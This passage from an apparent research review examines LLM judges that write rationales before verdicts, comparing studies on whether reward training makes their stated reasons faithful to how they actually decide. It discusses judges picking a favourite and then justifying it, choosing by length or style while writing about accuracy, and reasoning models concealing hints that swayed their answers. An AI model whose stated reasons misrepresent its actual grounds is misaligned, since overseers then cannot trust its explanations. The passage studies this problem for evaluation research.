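| Chen, Zhao and colleagues: agreement with human criteria | 30.2% | 27.4% | 35.3% |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues: marks that are right | 58.6% | 54.3% | 65.8% |
| Lai and colleagues: correct verdicts with matching reasons, 8B judge | 54.2% | 55.4% | 65.4% |
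| The same, 14B judge | 60.0% | 53.1% | 70.8% |

Outcome-only training made the reasons worse in five of the six rows, even where verdicts improved. Out of 1,000 comparisons, Lai and colleagues' 14B judge would go from 741 correct verdicts to 755, but correct verdicts with matching reasons would fall from 445 to 401. The 8B judge hardly changed, doing slightly better on HelpSteer3 and slightly worse on the other two benchmarks. Drift is therefore common in these studies but not inevitable.

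The fall in correct marks from 58.6% to 54.3% is the most relevant figure for the edit test, because a judge that picks a favourite response and then marks every criterion in its favour would make this kind of error. In a related run, Chen, Zhao and colleagues removed the reward for correct marks. As the outcome reward rose, the judge's marks agreed less and less with those of a separate model that saw one criterion at a time. If the marks do follow a favourite, editing them may still change the verdict, but editing the criteria probably won't. Random errors could also explain the fall in correct marks, but they should favour both responses, whereas a judge with a favourite should err mostly in that response's favour.

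Wang and colleagues found a similar sign in the wording of the judge's reasons. Under outcome-only training, the share that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%. They suggest that the judge often decides first and then praises the winner. This is plausible, but the format of the rationale also affects how often one-sided praise appears. Sun, Bai and colleagues prompt their judge to write an observation about each response under every criterion, and one-sided praise made up only 3.6% of its reasons even before their training. A template can apparently prevent this flaw without changing how a judge decides.

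### Poor reasons and later training

The quality of a judge's reasons may affect the models trained on its rewards. Lai and colleagues compared two judges with similar accuracy on HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B (74.1%) and RRM-32B (74.7%). The reasons missed the decisive point in 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 59.0% of RRM-32B's. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a copy of Qwen3-8B. The reward rose in both runs, but on independent tests the copy trained with Qwen3-14B improved and the copy trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

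Across all the judges used to train a model, the trained model's performance correlated at 0.947 with the share of HelpSteer3 comparisons on which the judge gave both the right verdict and matching reasons, but at only 0.366 with the judge's accuracy alone. Much of this gap seems to come from RRM-32B. For the six other judges, the correlations calculated from the study's tabulated results are about 0.90 and 0.81. Training the 14B judge only on outcomes also made its reasons worse without harming the model it trained, which averaged 59.4 points, against 59.1 with the untrained judge.

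Wang and colleagues also trained models with their two kinds of judge. On creative writing, the model trained with the judge that had learned from human reasons scored 69.1%, while the model trained with the outcome-only judge scored 62.0%. On difficult general prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

These results give weak evidence about what drives the verdicts. If RRM-32B had based its verdicts on sound grounds and merely explained them badly, a model trained on those verdicts should have improved. The model got worse, which suggests that the verdicts depended on shallow features, as many of the stated reasons implied. If so, the reasons were poor but described fairly accurately how RRM-32B judged. RRM-32B also differs from Qwen3-14B in size and training, and either difference could have affected the result.

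### Approved reasons can go unused

All three studies improved the reasons by rewarding them. Wang and colleagues multiply two scores,

$$R=R_{\text{rationale}}\times R_{\text{out}},$$

where $R_{\text{rationale}}$ is higher when the judge finds more of the human reasons and lists them early. A wrong verdict earns nothing, and neither does a right verdict without any matching reason. Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 only when the verdict is correct and a second model accepts the reasons. Chen, Zhao and colleagues add their rewards together, including one for marks,

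$$R_{\text{crit}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[\ell_i=\ell_i^{p}],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the judge's mark on criterion $i$ and $\ell_i^{p}$ is the mark from the model that sees only that criterion. They also use reference rubrics during training to guide the choice of criteria.

Verdicts became more accurate too. Wang and colleagues trained judges of two sizes, which averaged 82.9% and 84.6% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% and 80.3% after outcome-only training. The 4B judge that Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained improved less, from 78.3% to 79.7%. This may be because judges use their reasons, so better reasons lead to better verdicts. But human reasons also show a judge which features of a response matter, and it could learn to notice those features directly, without using the reasons it writes.

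None of these rewards measures whether the verdict depends on the reasons. A judge can earn the full reward under all three schemes by learning to write the reasons people give and separately learning to recognize the response people prefer. Such a judge would choose the same response even if someone replaced its reasons with the opposite ones, but training never includes that replacement.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the judge's reasons, it gave verdicts that were inconsistent with its own reasoning. Training had evidently improved the reasons it wrote without making its verdicts follow from them. Multiplying the scores for the reasons and the verdict fixes the visible inconsistency by requiring both to be right. Wang and colleagues say that their method escapes "deceptive alignment", their term for right verdicts with wrong reasons. It does reduce that combination, but a judge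 that gets both right might still reach its verdicts on grounds other than the reasons it writes.

In an edit test, the single-criterion model could supply the outside marks needed to predict a verdict under a new criterion. It would need checking first, because it was trained on marks from a larger model that also gave an overall verdict in the same text, and it may have learned to give the winner higher marks.

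### Checking the argument itself

Sun, Bai and colleagues' method, DECERT, evaluates the rationale as an argument for the verdict, without comparing it to a reference. It checks three things. Soundness measures whether the responses support the rationale's claims and whether its conclusions follow from them. Coverage measures whether the rationale addresses the important differences, which another model lists without seeing the rationale or the verdict. Decision support measures whether the verified comparisons are enough to justify the verdict.

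The calculation of decision support is a stricter form of the self-consistency check. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $\omega_k$, and the weights add up to 1. The verified text places the comparison on that criterion between $L_k$ and $U_k$, on a scale from −1 (B is better) to 1 (A is better). If the rationale says nothing about a criterion, the whole range remains open. The worst case for a verdict of A puts every comparison at the lower end of its range, and the worst case for B puts it at the upper end. The two worst-case margins are therefore

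$$m_A=\sum_k\omega_k L_k,\qquad m_B=-\sum_k\omega_k U_k.$$

The score for decision support is $(1+m)/2$, where $m$ is the margin for the verdict that the judge gave.

For code and science, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. Suppose a rationale establishes that A is better on correctness, that the responses tie on instructions and that B is clearer, but never mentions completeness. For a verdict of A,

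$$m_A=(0.40-0.15)-0.20=0.05.$$

The margin is still positive, so A wins even if B turns out to be more complete. The margin for a verdict of B is −0.45, and the rationale doesn't support that verdict. When Sun, Bai and colleagues reversed the verdicts of existing judgements and left the rationales unchanged, decision support fell noticeably in 95.5% of cases and soundness in only 1.0%.

The three checks can separate judgements that earn the same outcome reward. In one example, the question was how many hours light takes to travel $7.15\times10^{12}$ metres. Response A correctly gave 6.62 hours, while B made a conversion error and gave about five minutes. Two sampled judgements chose A. The first identified the error, but the second called B's five minutes factually correct and preferred A for its presentation. Both scored 1.0 on decision support, but the first scored 0.944 on soundness and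 the second 0.232.

When every sampled judgement of a case reached the correct verdict, Sun, Bai and colleagues paired the best rationale with the worst and trained the judge to prefer the best. These pairs made up about 3,000 of the 8,000 they used. On RM-Bench, the full method reached 67.0% accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B and 76.2% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 63.3% and 73.5% when the same data was used to train only on whether the verdict was correct. The gains suggest that differences between rationales are useful for training even when the verdicts are all correct.

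They also ran an experiment similar to the edit test, but instead of editing the judge's criteria, they edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important fact about it changed. They then checked whether the rationale changed too. Their training increased the share of rationales that updated the relevant assessment from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for Llama and from 30.5% to 7.3% for Qwen. Before training, at least 17.7% of Qwen's rationales therefore updated the assessment but also repeated a false claim.

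This is good evidence that the trained judges' rationales depend on the responses. The edit test concerns the next step, whether the verdict depends on the rationale. A judge could describe an edited response accurately and still base its verdict on a general impression. Sun, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses don't establish that the rationales reflect how the model decides.

### The claim that RM-R1 follows its own criteria

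Chen, Li and colleagues conclude, less cautiously, that RM-R1 learns to "faithfully follow its own criteria". They base this on a qualitative case study, the sickle-cell comparison, in which RM-R1's text does agree with its verdict.

The other judge skipped the imitation stage, so it is the purer example of outcome-only training. Its text also agrees with its verdict. It called A relevant, comprehensive and well organized, and chose A. If such agreement showed that a judge follows its criteria, it would show this for both judges.

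The case is also easy for a judge to pass, because all of RM-R1's standards favoured the same response and any weights would have given the same verdict. Cases in which the criteria disagree would be more informative. If accuracy favours A at 40% and two other standards favour B at 25% each, a judge that follows its weights has to choose B, even though accuracy has the largest weight. Checking many such cases would test self-consistency properly, and editing the weights would then test whether they affect the verdict.

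The models Lai and colleagues tested on HelpSteer3 included two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1. One was built on an ordinary instruction-tuned model and went through the imitation stage. The other started from an existing reasoning model and skipped that stage. The reasons missed the decisive point in 32.9% of the first version's correct verdicts and 50.7% of the second's, although accuracy was similar, at 75.1% and 73.2%. Both versions learned from the same kind of outcome reward, so the starting model and the imitation stage may influence the reasons more than the reward does. These results are consistent with the claim about faithfulness, because a judge can closely follow criteria that miss the decisive point.

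*RubricRM* (2026), which presents a judge for generated and edited images, is more careful and warns readers not to treat the judge's explicit dimensions, weights and scores as guaranteed causal explanations of its decisions.

### The case for leaving the reasoning unscored

Scoring a judge's reasons to improve them could make them less honest. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), a review of research up to April 2025, reports a result of this kind for reasoning models. On a narrow test of whether models mention a cue that influenced their answer, models trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning did better than models trained with reward models that evaluate the reasoning text. For example, if a model switches to an option because the question says an expert favours it, the model should say so.

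A likely reason is that admitting to following a hint looks like poor reasoning. A reward model that reads the text will probably give a higher score to an argument based on the question, even if the hint decided the answer. An outcome reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, so it doesn't favor either explanation.

The same could happen with judges. If a judge prefers longer responses, "B is more detailed" is a weak reason, but readers can learn from it what drives the verdict. A reward for human-like reasons might teach the judge to write about accuracy while still choosing by length. Wang and colleagues found that reasons about style alone became substantially more common under outcome-only training and returned almost to their original level when they also rewarded the reasons. The judge trained with both rewards may have relied less on style or merely mentioned it less.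 RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads a judge, provides some evidence that it relied less on style. On the benchmark's chat comparisons, the larger judge's accuracy was 74.9% with the combined reward and 68.7% with the outcome reward alone.

*RFEval* (2026) inserted altered reasoning into the output of general reasoning models and checked whether their later text and answers followed from it consistently. Supervised fine-tuning tended to preserve this kind of faithfulness, but adding reinforcement learning that rewards format and correctness could reduce it. Accuracy had no significant association with faithfulness once the analysis controlled for the model and the task, so a judge's accuracy may also be a poor guide to whether it uses its criteria.

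The results from Pan and colleagues' review concern whether the text mentions an influence on the answer, while those from *RFEval* concern whether the answer depends on the text, so the two are compatible. Outcome-only training could make a judge more likely to mention that it favours long responses and also make its verdicts depend less on its written criteria. The closest result for judges is the small effect of outcome-only training on Wu and colleagues' biology graders, but it concerns mark schemes written by people.
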